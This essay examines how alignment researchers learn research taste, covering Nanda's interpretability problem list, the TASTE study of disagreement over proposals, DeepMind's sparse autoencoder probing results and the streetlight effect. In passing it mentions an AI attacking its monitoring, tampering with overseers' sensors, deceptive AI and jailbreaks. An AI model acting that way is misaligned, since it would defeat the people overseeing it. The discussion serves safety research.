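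The exercise meets several of Ericsson's conditions, since it has a clear goal, fairly quick feedback and time for reflection, but it usually lacks a teacher who knows what each trainee needs to practise. It also differs from conceptual alignment problems in an important way, because each puzzle has a correct answer and somebody has already found a good way to ask the question. The exercise might therefore help a trainee reason carefully about whether corrigibility is a coherent idea, but it gives her no practice at noticing that she should be asking a different question.

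The evidence that doing the puzzles helps consists mostly of impressions from Arnold and people who have tried it. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who do the puzzles become better at research than people who spend the same hours on research itself. One aspiring alignment researcher who wanted to use deliberate practice was sure that physics problems would make them better at research but doubted that the gain would be worth the time. Gobet and Sala's results on chess and memory training are a reason to doubt the gain itself. The most likely benefit is getting better at similar puzzles, and perhaps at judging how sure to be.

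Trainees can get some of the same feedback from their own work. Before running an experiment, a trainee could write down how likely she thinks each result is, then score herself afterwards. Kahneman and Klein recommend a related method called a *premortem*, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. Rahtz did much the same before his runs. These methods take little time, and the trainee needs to worry much less about transfer because she is practising the task she wants to improve at.

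She would find it hard to tell whether her predictions were improving, though. Suppose she gives a 70% chance to results that happen 70% of the time. She scores 0.18 when she is right and 0.98 when she is wrong, so each score depends largely on luck. To have a good chance of detecting a 10% improvement, she would need about 1,200 predictions before the training and 1,200 after. At three experiments a week, that would take more than 17 years.

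## Beginner project lists and a test of expert judgement

Trainees get very little practice at choosing research problems, and they get none when they work from a beginner list, because someone more experienced has already decided which questions are worth asking. This usually helps, since a newcomer would probably choose badly. But a trainee who goes from one listed problem to the next could become a good experimenter without ever learning to choose problems.

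### Two hundred problems

The list that came up in the argument over MATS is Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. He began publishing it in December 2022, as a series of posts for people who wanted to enter the field. It has nine categories, including toy language models, algorithmic tasks, image models and reinforcement learning. Each post explains why Nanda thinks the area matters and gives some advice before listing the problems. He rated them by difficulty:

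| Rating | What Nanda meant by it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Good for a beginner, a few days to two weeks | Explain how a tiny network sorts a list of fixed length |
| B | Possible for a beginner, but at least several weeks | Explain how GPT-2 Small continues "Monday, Tuesday" with "Wednesday" |
| C | Harder or vaguer, perhaps a two- to three-month internship | Explain how a language model recalls a fact |
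| D | Ambitious, and only a rough idea so far | Explain why a network can get worse and then better again as it grows |

He also starred the problems he found exciting, and said this was entirely a matter of his own taste. He hoped some newcomers would make real discoveries, but told them that a failed project that taught them something was still a big win.

Jay Bailey, a reader of the series, turned it into a table, the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*. He explains in *Spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability* that he wanted to see all the problems in one document and ideally sort them by difficulty. He expected sorting by difficulty to be the most common use, and the spreadsheet includes instructions for it. Someone who uses it that way is mostly choosing how hard a project she wants.

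Volunteers record finished work in another column of the spreadsheet. In July 2023 it had entries for only 12 problems, according to *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023), a page where people bet on how many would eventually have one. Among the first 90 problems, about 16 now have an entry, including 10 of the 29 on algorithmic tasks, 6 of the 38 on circuits in real language models, and none of the 23 on toy language models. The share with entries varied even more by difficulty, with 7 of the 11 problems that Nanda had rated A having one, compared with 9 of the other 79.

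These numbers are almost certainly too low, since someone who solves a problem has little reason to update a spreadsheet. Some entries are only partial solutions. More importantly for trainees, nobody recorded what the people who tried these problems did next, so the spreadsheet roughly shows which questions attracted beginners but not whether those beginners became better researchers.

In July 2024 Nanda added a note saying that he no longer recommended the list as a reliable source of problems worth working on. A year later he turned against toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, the category with the most recorded work. Views should change like this in a young field, but a trainee who had learned her taste from the list, even well enough to predict his stars perfectly, would have had to unlearn some of it within three years.

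### What the open letter wanted taught

*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* criticises the idea that every problem in interpretability will need solving eventually, so it hardly matters which one a researcher picks. That idea could justify a list like Nanda's, though the letter doesn't mention his. The writer thought independent researchers in particular had to be good at choosing problems, because they often can't afford the frequent experiments that correct some of the mistakes made by researchers at AI companies. The writer had looked through the previous MATS cohort's seminars and found only two on research method or strategy: a debate about how much to invest in interpretability and a seminar on technical writing.

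A MATS representative replied that the programme had also run workshops on breaking problems down and choosing a strategy, and that staff discussed research strategy with participants one to one. This was partly meant to teach originality, for instance by starting from a way AI could cause harm and working backwards to something a researcher could do about it now. The letter-writer was pleased and said that MATS already seemed to be doing most of what the letter asked for.

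So the two sides largely agreed that a programme should teach people to choose problems. Neither had evidence that seminars or workshops do this, and the null results that Feldon and colleagues found for short courses are a reason to doubt it. The letter-writer also accepted that people who join a team with a clear agenda need this skill much less, because somebody else sets the strategy. Years of working on other people's problems may prepare them quite well.

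The letter-writer also suggested that training programmes should put more effort into producing good critics, because people will need to be able to find flaws in research if AI systems come to produce most of it. This suggestion looks more important now than it did in 2023. The MATS representative thought the line between producing and criticising research was less clear than the suggestion implied.

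### A month, then days, then fortnights

In September 2025 Nanda published a new plan for beginners, in which lists and borrowed ideas are only a starting point. He gives them at most a month to learn the basics, such as building a small language model and using the main interpretability techniques. They then spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that they work in sprints of one to two weeks. After each sprint they review what happened and drop the project unless it is going really well.

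The order comes from how quickly each skill produces feedback:

| Time until feedback | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments, and interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's main ideas, exploring without getting stuck, and writing up results |
| Weeks | Deciding which experiment to do next, when to give up on a direction, and which ideas are bad without trying them |
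| Months | Coming up with good ideas |

Nanda adds that many of the skills people learn quickly have a part that takes longer to learn. A beginner soon learns to read a plot, for example, but needs much more time to learn to notice when a convincing plot doesn't support her claim. He also thinks people learn to recognise bad ideas before they learn to have good ones.

He advises beginners not to worry about choosing well at first, and to "cheat" by extending a published paper or asking a mentor for an idea. Later they should spend an hour writing down at least 20 ideas of their own and working out which are best. Under this plan, the newcomer with GPT-2 Small would have spent a few days on her mood experiment instead of a month, and would be deciding for herself what to drop within about two months.

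That seems clearly better than working through a list, though she still wouldn't see what her abandoned projects might have found. Nanda bases the plan on his experience as a mentor. He says people who are completely new to interpretability often publish a paper at a top conference after a few months in his MATS group. But he picks them from a large pool of applicants, and he hasn't compared the plan with another one.

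### Learning to predict a mentor

Nanda thinks that talent matters but that people mostly learn research taste. He compares it to training a neural network, which needs a lot of examples. A trainee can learn faster by finding more examples or by getting more out of each one, and he suggests several ways to do so:

- Before meeting her mentor, she writes down her questions and the answers she expects. When an answer surprises her, she asks for the reasoning and repeats it in her own words until the mentor agrees that she has understood it.
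- She rates her own project ideas out of ten before looking at the mentor's ratings.
- She reads the introduction to a paper, stops, and predicts the methods and results.
- She keeps a log of why each experiment seemed worth doing, and goes back to it after the project to see what she got wrong.

He warns that people tend to become confident in their ideas long before the ideas are any good. He therefore thinks it can be useful to pursue an exciting idea once or twice and watch it fail.

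Nanda also warns that taste from other fields often translates poorly and can bring bad habits. He doesn't give evidence for this, but it fits what psychologists have found about experts in neighbouring specialities. If a good physicist's sense of which problems are promising doesn't carry over to interpretability, a sense of which toy models are promising, learned from practice projects, might not carry over to frontier models either. But work on toy models is much closer to work on frontier models than physics is to interpretability, and Nanda may mean only that newcomers from established fields expect too much rigour or too much theory.

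The mentor exercises are also limited by the mentor's taste, and Nanda warns that many mentors may have poor taste, or taste that doesn't suit interpretability. If experienced researchers disagree about which projects are good, two trainees with different mentors could both do the exercises perfectly and learn opposite lessons.

### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how much researchers disagree. They mainly wanted to test whether AI models can judge research proposals, which would be useful for automating safety research. To do this, they needed to know what good human judgement looked like, so they recruited ten researchers through MATS and Constellation, an independent AI safety research centre. The researchers had six months to four years of experience in technical AI safety.

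An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the proposals. It started from 93 real proposals that experienced researchers had pitched to a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and worked out what question might have prompted each. It then wrote many new proposals to answer these questions. After several rounds of filtering, 45 questions remained, with three proposals for each. One proposal was to study whether an AI system could attack its monitoring more successfully if it had seen side effects of the monitoring, such as delays.

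Four researchers rated the proposals for each question from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. A score of 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, 3 meant something a MATS participant might suggest over lunch, and 5 meant an idea at the level of a full-time researcher. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

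Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who hadn't been part of the discussion. Choosing at random would give 50% agreement.

| Confidence of the first researcher | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
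| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Before the discussions, the researchers agreed about as often as expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't help, since overall agreement afterwards was 49%. Only the judgements in which someone was still strongly confident after a discussion were clearly better than chance, and these made up fewer than one in five comparisons.

Baig and colleagues think the discussions themselves helped, because averaging two partners' original scores gave only 57% agreement. Talking to a partner may have shown people which of their opinions deserved confidence. But the 68% figure comes from only 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 12 points either way, and chance could easily explain the rise from 59%.

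### What they disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' conversations and used an AI model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The results give some idea of how far training could reduce this disagreement.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, novelty and practicality | 21% |
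| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Misreading, confusing text, unclear instructions and gaps in knowledge account for 37%. These have little to do with taste, and more time and reading would probably remove most of them. Different expectations about facts are closer to what people mean by taste, and running the experiment could in principle settle them. A researcher could gradually improve by keeping track of her predictions.

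It is much less clear what a trainee should learn from disagreements about what matters. In one discussion, a researcher liked a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to break its rules) leave detectable traces, because she thought it was a simple and sensible first step. Her partner thought it wasn't new enough and preferred another proposal. They understood each other's reasons but hardly changed their rankings. A trainee who worked with either of them would learn a consistent way of choosing projects, but wouldn't learn whether it was the right one.

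### How good could the judgements be?

Agreement of 53% sounds hopeless, but it is compatible with each researcher having some skill. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that every researcher picks it with probability *p*, and that their mistakes are independent. Two researchers agree if they are both right or both wrong:

chance of agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If *p* is 0.62, this comes to 0.38 + 0.14, or about 53%, so each researcher could be picking the better proposal 62% of the time. If each picked it 80% of the time, they would agree 68% of the time. Small amounts of skill are hard to see in agreement between two people because both make mistakes. But an agreement rate of 53% is also too close to 50% to rule out that they had no skill.

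The calculation could also overstate how accurate the researchers' judgement is. Researchers who follow the same fashion or share a blind spot will agree more often without being right more often, and all ten came through the same two organisations. Nobody carried out the 135 projects, so the study can't show whether the judgements were correct, even where the researchers agreed most.

There are good reasons to expect more agreement in ordinary research. The same model wrote all the proposals, and Baig and colleagues had already filtered out the weakest, so the proposals may often have been close in quality. About 72% of scores were 2 or 3. People who can tell an excellent project from a hopeless one may still have no consistent opinion about two mediocre ones. Six minutes is also a short time to judge a four-month project, and some researchers judged topics outside their own area.

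A less formal trial by the same team suggests that disagreement isn't limited to quick ratings. In December 2025 they had an earlier AI system write 40 proposals, chose the two they thought best, and entered them in a real selection round for Anthropic's fellowship. The selectors didn't know that an AI had written them, and nobody noticed. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last. Two proposals are very little evidence, and the best of 40 poor ideas may still be poor, but the team presumably didn't expect either of their choices to come last.

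### The 92 clearest pairs

For the test of AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The preferred answers matched scores from researchers outside the original discussion 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues call this figure expert accuracy, although it measures agreement between people.

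The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The other 18 models scored between 41% and 59%, not clearly better than guessing. The newest model tested came out in July 2026, so later models may do better. Some models chose differently when the two proposals swapped places, and many gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to.

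The gap between 60% and 77% is less certain than it looks. Four proposals each appear in ten pairs. On the 52 pairs that include none of them, expert agreement falls to about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. The preferred answers also come from only six of the ten researchers. One supplied 38 of the 92 and another supplied 27, so the models were largely failing to predict the taste of two people.

Some of the models saw examples of the researchers' earlier ratings before making their predictions, which resembles Nanda's exercise of predicting a mentor's answers. With examples added to the scoring instructions, Moonshot's Kimi K3 improved from 59% to 66%, but Claude Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models often relied on crude rules about which techniques each researcher liked. A trainee could make the same mistake, which is a good reason to follow Nanda's advice and ask mentors to explain their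 answers.

The researchers also tended to prefer proposals that the AI models rated as more novel and less practical. The relationship was only moderate, and the models may have been wrong about what is practical. Still, people who use the spreadsheet as Bailey expected start by sorting for the easiest problems, which is sensible for learning to run experiments but may be poor practice for choosing research that experienced people would value.

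### Does experience help?

If people learn taste on the job, a researcher with four years of experience should judge better than one with six months. The published results don't show whether this is true, because Baig and colleagues report an agreement rate for each researcher without matching the rates to years of experience. Before discussion, the ten researchers' rates ranged from 45% to 61%, each based on between 12 and 53 comparisons. Ten equally able people would produce about as wide a range by chance, so the study provides no evidence that any of the researchers had better taste than the others.

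Samples this small could miss a large difference, so this isn't evidence against learning. The study also included no beginners. Someone who had never done research might have rated the proposals just as well, or preferred the ones that every experienced person thought were bad.

Low agreement isn't peculiar to alignment. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of submitted papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of these papers, and the organisers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if they repeated the whole process. So the committees agreed 77% of the time, the same figure as for the 92 pairs, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Each committee rejected roughly three-quarters of the papers, and two committees doing that at random would agree on about 62%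 of them:

0.25² + 0.75² = 0.0625 + 0.5625 ≈ 62%

The reviewers were also judging finished papers, whose results they could read. If experts often can't agree on whether completed work is good, it's not surprising that they disagree about plans. Machine learning has made rapid progress anyway, so a field can apparently do well without much agreement about individual projects. It may be enough for researchers to recognise the worst ideas and try a wide variety of the rest.

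This makes it hard to say whether a trainee's choices have improved, because there is no reliable answer to compare them with. When the newcomer disagrees with her mentor about a project, she may have poor taste, or the project may be one of the many that experts disagree about. She could find out more by asking three or four people instead of one, and by giving their answers the most weight when they are confident and agree independently.

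A training programme could go further by using the TASTE ratings for practice, since Baig and colleagues share them with safety researchers on request. At six minutes per proposal, a trainee could judge all 50 in about five hours and then check her judgements on 92 pairs, which is far more feedback than she would get from years of choosing her own projects. She might only learn what two researchers like, so the programme could test her on proposals that other people had rated or, better, on old proposals for projects that somebody has since completed. Nobody seems to have tried this yet.

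## Sparse autoencoders and the preference for measurable problems

Asking several researchers to rate a project helps less if they all share a bias. Critics of alignment research think most of the field is biased toward problems where progress is easy to measure. Practice projects could strengthen this bias because their feedback is quick and clear. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on a problem with excellent feedback, and later decided that it had learned very little from that feedback.

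### A dictionary for activations

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which is one reason why labelling neurons one at a time works badly. A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for getting round this. It is a second, simpler network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a long dictionary:

activations ≈ *f*₁ × *d*₁ + *f*₂ × *d*₂ + *f*₃ × *d*₃ + …

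Each dictionary entry *d* is a fixed list of numbers, like the newcomer's *v* for mood, and its *f* measures how strongly that entry is present. GPT-2 Small has 768 activations at a given layer for each piece of a word. A dictionary for that layer might have 25,000 entries, but only about 50 of the *f* values would be nonzero for any one piece.

Nobody tells the sparse autoencoder what the entries should mean. Training adjusts it to make this total as small as possible:

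reconstruction error + penalty × (sum of the *f* values)

The first part keeps the rewritten version close to the original, and the second forces it to use few entries. Researchers hoped that each entry would then stand for one concept a person could recognise. The newcomer had to decide in advance to look for mood, but a good dictionary might have shown her that concept along with thousands of others she hadn't thought of.

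In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's team gave its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. It tracked progress with two scores. *Sparsity* is how few entries the dictionary uses at a time. The other score measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its real activations:

share recovered = (loss with activations deleted − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with activations deleted − normal loss)

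Suppose a model's normal loss is 3, and it rises to 10 when the activations are removed and to 3.35 when they are replaced with the reconstruction. The share recovered is 6.65 / 7, or 95%. If a new design lowers the loss to 3.21 with the same number of entries, the share rises to 97%. Researchers can quickly measure this improvement and agree that it happened, but they can't say what the new dictionary lets anyone do that the old one didn't, or whether the missing 3% contains what a safety researcher most needs to see.

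The team came to much the same view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders could give a readable account of any activation. The team feels it learned little about this in the six months after Anthropic published its best-known paper on the method in 2023. It did find that nothing broke when it applied the method to frontier models, and that some new designs scored better. But a perfect score seemed out of reach, and nobody knew what an improved but still imperfect score meant.

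### A test that doesn't mention interpretability

The team learned more when it tested the dictionaries on a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that if the method was on the way to something important, it should already be useful for a task that people could describe without mentioning interpretability. They chose the task of detecting when a user is asking a model for help with something harmful.

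The standard tool for this is a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A *sparse probe* does the same with only a few of the *f* values from a dictionary. The team expected the sparse probe to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental features of its training examples.

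They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 of a different kind. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, and the test used jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Other prompts only looked harmful, such as a quoted dangerous request with an instruction to repeat it in capital letters.

| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | Unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
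| Linear probe on all the activations | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |
| Sparse probe using one dictionary entry | Failed even on its training examples | Much worse |
| Sparse probe using about 20 entries | Good | Clearly worse than the linear probe |

Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts when it used the reconstruction, so the dictionary seems to have lost information relevant to the probe's task.

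The dictionaries were useful in one way, which was to reveal accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The team cleaned these up, which may have helped the linear probe win, since it could otherwise have learned to look for brackets. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could uncover this kind of problem too, and their sparse probes failed to beat simpler ones consistently. They had wanted the dictionaries to win, and they write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they were "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong method to compare against.

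Several independent projects had looked for a task where sparse autoencoders clearly beat simpler methods, and had found few. This worried Smith and colleagues more than their own result, which they didn't think justified a change of direction. The team moved most of its effort to other work and suggested that the whole field had over-invested in sparse autoencoders. It still considers them a powerful way to discover things nobody was looking for, but thinks researchers who already know what they want to detect do better to collect examples of it.

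A negative result on a method that many people were excited about is worth having, so 2024 was not a wasted year. The team complains that it could have had the result much sooner. It had several strong researchers and could have run a test like this at almost any point. A simpler case, where practice clearly does make people miss something, can help us judge whether earlier practice contributed to the delay.

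### Jars of 23, 49 and 3

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water using three jars, A, B and C. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes one of these problems, in which the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units.

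After five problems that all worked this way, people met some that only looked the same.

| Jars A, B and C | Target | B − A − 2C | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 127 and 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| 23, 49 and 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 28, 76 and 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

In the second row, the practised method works, but so does filling A and pouring off C once. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), report that over 80% of people kept using the long method on problems like this. In the third row, only the short method works. On that kind of problem, a few minutes of practice produced negative transfer, with 64% of the practised group failing, compared with 5% of people who hadn't done the first five problems.

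Luchins's participants were not experts, so Bilalić and colleagues ran a similar experiment with strong chess players. They showed the players a position with a famous five-move win and a less familiar three-move win, and asked for the shortest win. Half of the international masters found the three-move win, as did 18% of the masters, but none of the candidate masters, the next level down, did. The researchers then moved one piece so that the famous sequence no longer worked, and everyone who had missed the shorter win found it.

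The same three psychologists explain why in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010). They tracked the eyes of candidate masters who had found a familiar win and all said they were looking for a shorter one. The players honestly believed they were searching, but they kept looking mainly at the squares that mattered for the familiar win. A researcher who sincerely says she has considered the alternatives to her favourite method could be making the same mistake.

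The study also gives a reason not to blame practice too much. Average club players never found the three-move win, even without the famous sequence to distract them. The distraction made the experts perform like players about three standard deviations weaker, but international masters still did much better than beginners would have, and the best players were the least affected. If research skill works this way, a trainee who avoids practice to keep an open mind will probably still fail to find the solution.

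Fixation also depends on whether the familiar move seems to work. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) used positions where the familiar move was a blunder. All the experts and most of the novices avoided it, and their eyes gradually moved away from it. Improving the scores of sparse autoencoders was more like the second row of the table. The method kept giving answers that were right by its own standard, so nothing forced researchers to look for another method.

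All of this evidence is about people spending a few minutes choosing between solutions to a problem somebody else set. It shows that practice can narrow a person's search without them noticing, but not that a month of working with a toy model gives someone a lasting preference for toy models. A whole field can also search in the wrong place even when nobody in it has a bad habit.

### Rubies and diamonds

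Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, tested this with 180 participants, most of them students, who played an online game in groups of five. Each round had five mountains, each hiding topazes (a 60% chance), rubies (20%) or diamonds (20%). In one version these were worth 1, 6 and 11 respectively. Players took turns picking a mountain, and several could pick the same one without having to share the gems. Everyone then saw what the chosen mountains contained, and the group picked once more.

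In some rounds the players knew nothing at the start, and in others they could see what one mountain held. If it held topazes, they ignored it and explored the rest, and if it held diamonds, they all took them. But when it held rubies, the groups explored much less and earned about 5% less than groups who had been told nothing. In rounds where there were diamonds to find, the groups shown rubies were 56% less likely to find them.

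The players had good reasons for this, as the arithmetic shows. An unknown mountain is worth on average

0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 11 = 4

A player who takes the rubies twice gets 12. One who explores alone gets 4 on average, and then has a 20% chance of having found diamonds and an 80% chance of going back to the rubies:

4 + (0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 6) = 11

So a player who expects nobody else to explore should take the rubies. But suppose the group explores all four unknown mountains. The chance that at least one holds diamonds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and everyone can use what the others find:

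4 + (0.59 × 11 + 0.41 × 6) ≈ 13

Everyone would do better if everyone explored, but each player would do even better by taking the rubies while the others explored, so too few people explore. In some rounds, Hoelzemann and colleagues made this free-riding less attractive by limiting how many players could profit from the same mountain. The effect was weaker when the limit was three players and disappeared when it was one.

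They found a similar pattern in research on the genetics of disease. In 1982 a study linked Tangier disease, which causes very low levels of "good" cholesterol, to a moderately promising gene. Researchers concentrated on that gene, and nobody found the real cause until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a disorder of the colon, turned up only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and found the cause in 1991, with a similar number of publications. Across thousands of diseases, a moderately promising early find made a later breakthrough 16 percentage points less likely and delayed it by almost three years on average.

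Diseases with mediocre early findings might be harder to make progress on. To account for this, the researchers used scientists' tendency to start with genes that people share with laboratory mice, which are cheaper to study. How promising these genes are for a given disease is close to random. The result held when the researchers used only this variation. They also found no clear effect for the diseases with the most scientists working on them, which is consistent with the game.

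Sparse autoencoders are a lot like the rubies in the game, a known reward that players can take instead of exploring. The method was new, it worked on large models, and each paper made the next one easier to write. If only 5% of mountains held diamonds and 75% held topazes, exploring all four unknown mountains would give each player about 9.4, well below the 12 from taking the rubies twice. The whole group would then be right to keep taking the rubies. Whether alignment researchers are wrong to prefer measurable problems therefore depends on how likely work on the harder ones is to succeed, and hardly anyone agrees about that.

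### Alice, Bob and Carol

The best-known version of the complaint in alignment is *The Field of AI Alignment*, a December 2024 post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He asks why most of the field works on easy problems instead of the ones that must be solved for humanity to survive. He assumes that this is happening and links to other posts that argue for it, so his post is useful mainly for its explanations of why it happens.

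One explanation is about who stays in the field. Suppose Alice and Bob both finish a computer science degree and get a few months of support. Alice works on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people can't check. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob works on something easier and has results to show, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can measure whether his work matters.

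The effect can be very strong. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 30% of the first group and 80% of the second continue. After three years, one or two people are left on the hard problems (50 × 0.3³) and about 26 on the easy ones (50 × 0.8³). Around 95% of those remaining work on easy problems, though nobody has changed their mind or learned a bad habit.

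Wentworth's other explanation does involve something like a habit. Carol also starts on eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors. She sees nowhere to start, so within seconds she turns back to an easier version. Afterwards she finds a reason for doing so, for example that work on the easier version will make useful marginal progress.

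This probably happens, and many people will recognise it in themselves. But the explanation is hard to test. Wentworth says that someone who flinches from a problem can always find a rationalisation. That may be true, but people who thought carefully and chose the easier version for good reasons will also have an explanation, so we would need some other way to tell Carol apart from them. He admits that selection would favour easy work even if easy work were the right thing to do.

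### Building a streetlight

The critic who reconstructed interpretability's unspoken case for easy problems also complains that empirical researchers start with what is easy to study, which means today's language models and the concepts in them that people already understand. The critic thinks researchers expand beyond these too slowly and don't seem very worried about it. When someone replied that interpretability researchers would get to the harder questions in time, the critic said that this is exactly what searching under a streetlight looks like.

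One defender of empirical work answered that no topic is easy to measure until somebody builds the tools to measure it. Only a few hundred people, perhaps a thousand, work on interpretability full-time, so a question may be unstudied because nobody has got round to it rather than because experiments can't address it. The defender also expected the most useful research to come from people who try something very simple, get a surprising result and follow it up. If so, nobody can identify that research in advance by asking which projects address the hard part.

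The same person asked why there should be exactly one hard part, and why it should be the part that looks hardest now. The critic compared the hard part to a mountain seen from far away, which people can sensibly talk about climbing before they know how many routes or summits it has. They can also rule things out from a distance, by arguing that any solution must deal with some difficulty and checking whether a piece of research does. This works well for showing that the research isn't a complete solution, but much less well for showing that it won't lead to one, since a surprising result could change what people think the difficulties are.

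Another defender pointed out that some old-school researchers in language processing and computer vision once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers that made no progress on real understanding. GPT-2 was unpopular with many academics, yet larger versions of the same design became the most capable AI systems. Work that doesn't seem to address the hard part of a problem can therefore lead to progress on it. But this defender also thought that at least 90% of papers at a leading machine learning conference contribute nothing to advanced AI. And the people who built larger language models could measure their progress by the loss on predicting text, which turned out to track what they cared about, while the score used by the sparse autoencoder team did not.

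### Telling habit, incentives and judgement apart

Researchers might crowd onto measurable problems because they learned to in training, because incentives reward it, or because they have judged that hard problems aren't worth attempting yet. All three produce the same pattern, and critics tend to switch between them without saying so. If habit is responsible, a training programme should change its exercises. If incentives are responsible, changing the exercises wouldn't change what the field works on, and if researchers have judged correctly, no change is needed.

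Some evidence would separate them, though nobody seems to have collected it.

| Test | If habit is the cause | If incentives are the cause | If it is a reasoned bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give researchers several years' pay with no need to publish | Most carry on as before | Many move to harder problems | Most carry on, and can say why |
| Show that a popular method fails on a task that matters | They are slow to leave and look for other uses for it | They leave once funders and reviewers lose interest | They leave quickly, ideally after a result they named in advance |
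| Assign newcomers by lot to an easily measured first project or an open-ended one | The first group later chooses more measurable problems | The two groups later choose alike | They choose alike, unless one group has learned something about what is tractable |

A training programme could run the third test. After a year or two, it would need to ask people who don't know who was in which group to rate how measurable each participant's later projects are.

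The 2024 episode gives a little evidence of this kind. DeepMind's team designed a fair test of its own favourite method, published the failure and moved on, which suggests that its members weren't stuck in a habit. But the team was slow to run the test, and it admits to a bias towards intellectually satisfying techniques. Incentives probably contributed too. Papers on sparse autoencoders were easy to compare, and some people in the field suspect that interpretability attracts newcomers partly because its skills lead to well-paid jobs in machine learning. The team denies that it later turned to practical work to prove itself useful to Google.

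### Do proxy tasks cure the problem?

The team's remedy is to tie each project to a proxy task. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests judging a proxy task by whether success at it would make you believe you were closer to the goal. Reconstruction scores fail this test, because a rise from 95% to 97% shouldn't convince anyone that they are closer to catching a deceptive AI.

Researchers still choose a proxy task partly because they can measure it, so it can bring back the same problem in a less obvious form. For example, a lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every lie that matters. The team warns about this problem and advises researchers to keep asking how success on the task could fail to reflect progress toward the goal, and to change the task when that happens.

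The test on harmful prompts has a weakness of this kind. A linear probe needs labelled examples, and people can easily label requests for help with a crime, but not examples of a hidden goal that nobody has noticed. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to be best at finding such things, and comparing detectors on harmful prompts hardly measures that. The result is strong evidence against using them to detect harmful requests, but weaker evidence about their ability to find unnoticed problems, which is what many researchers most wanted them for.

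Hidden-goal exercises like the one by Marks and colleagues come closer, but they also have problems. The team points out that investigators could search a set of training documents, a small share of which were obviously suspicious, so some of the successful methods amounted to a clever text search. Nobody knows whether these methods would work on a model whose training data contained no such clues.

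Timing is another difficulty. The team tries to find out within about two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops it if there are no signs of progress. This rule would have saved the team months on sparse autoencoders, but it would also have stopped Alice, who had nothing to show after several months. The team accepts the objection that undirected work may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and wants some of the field to do it, but thinks too many people already prefer it. This is almost the opposite of Wentworth's complaint. Both may be right, since an undirected project can still stay close to what is easy to study.

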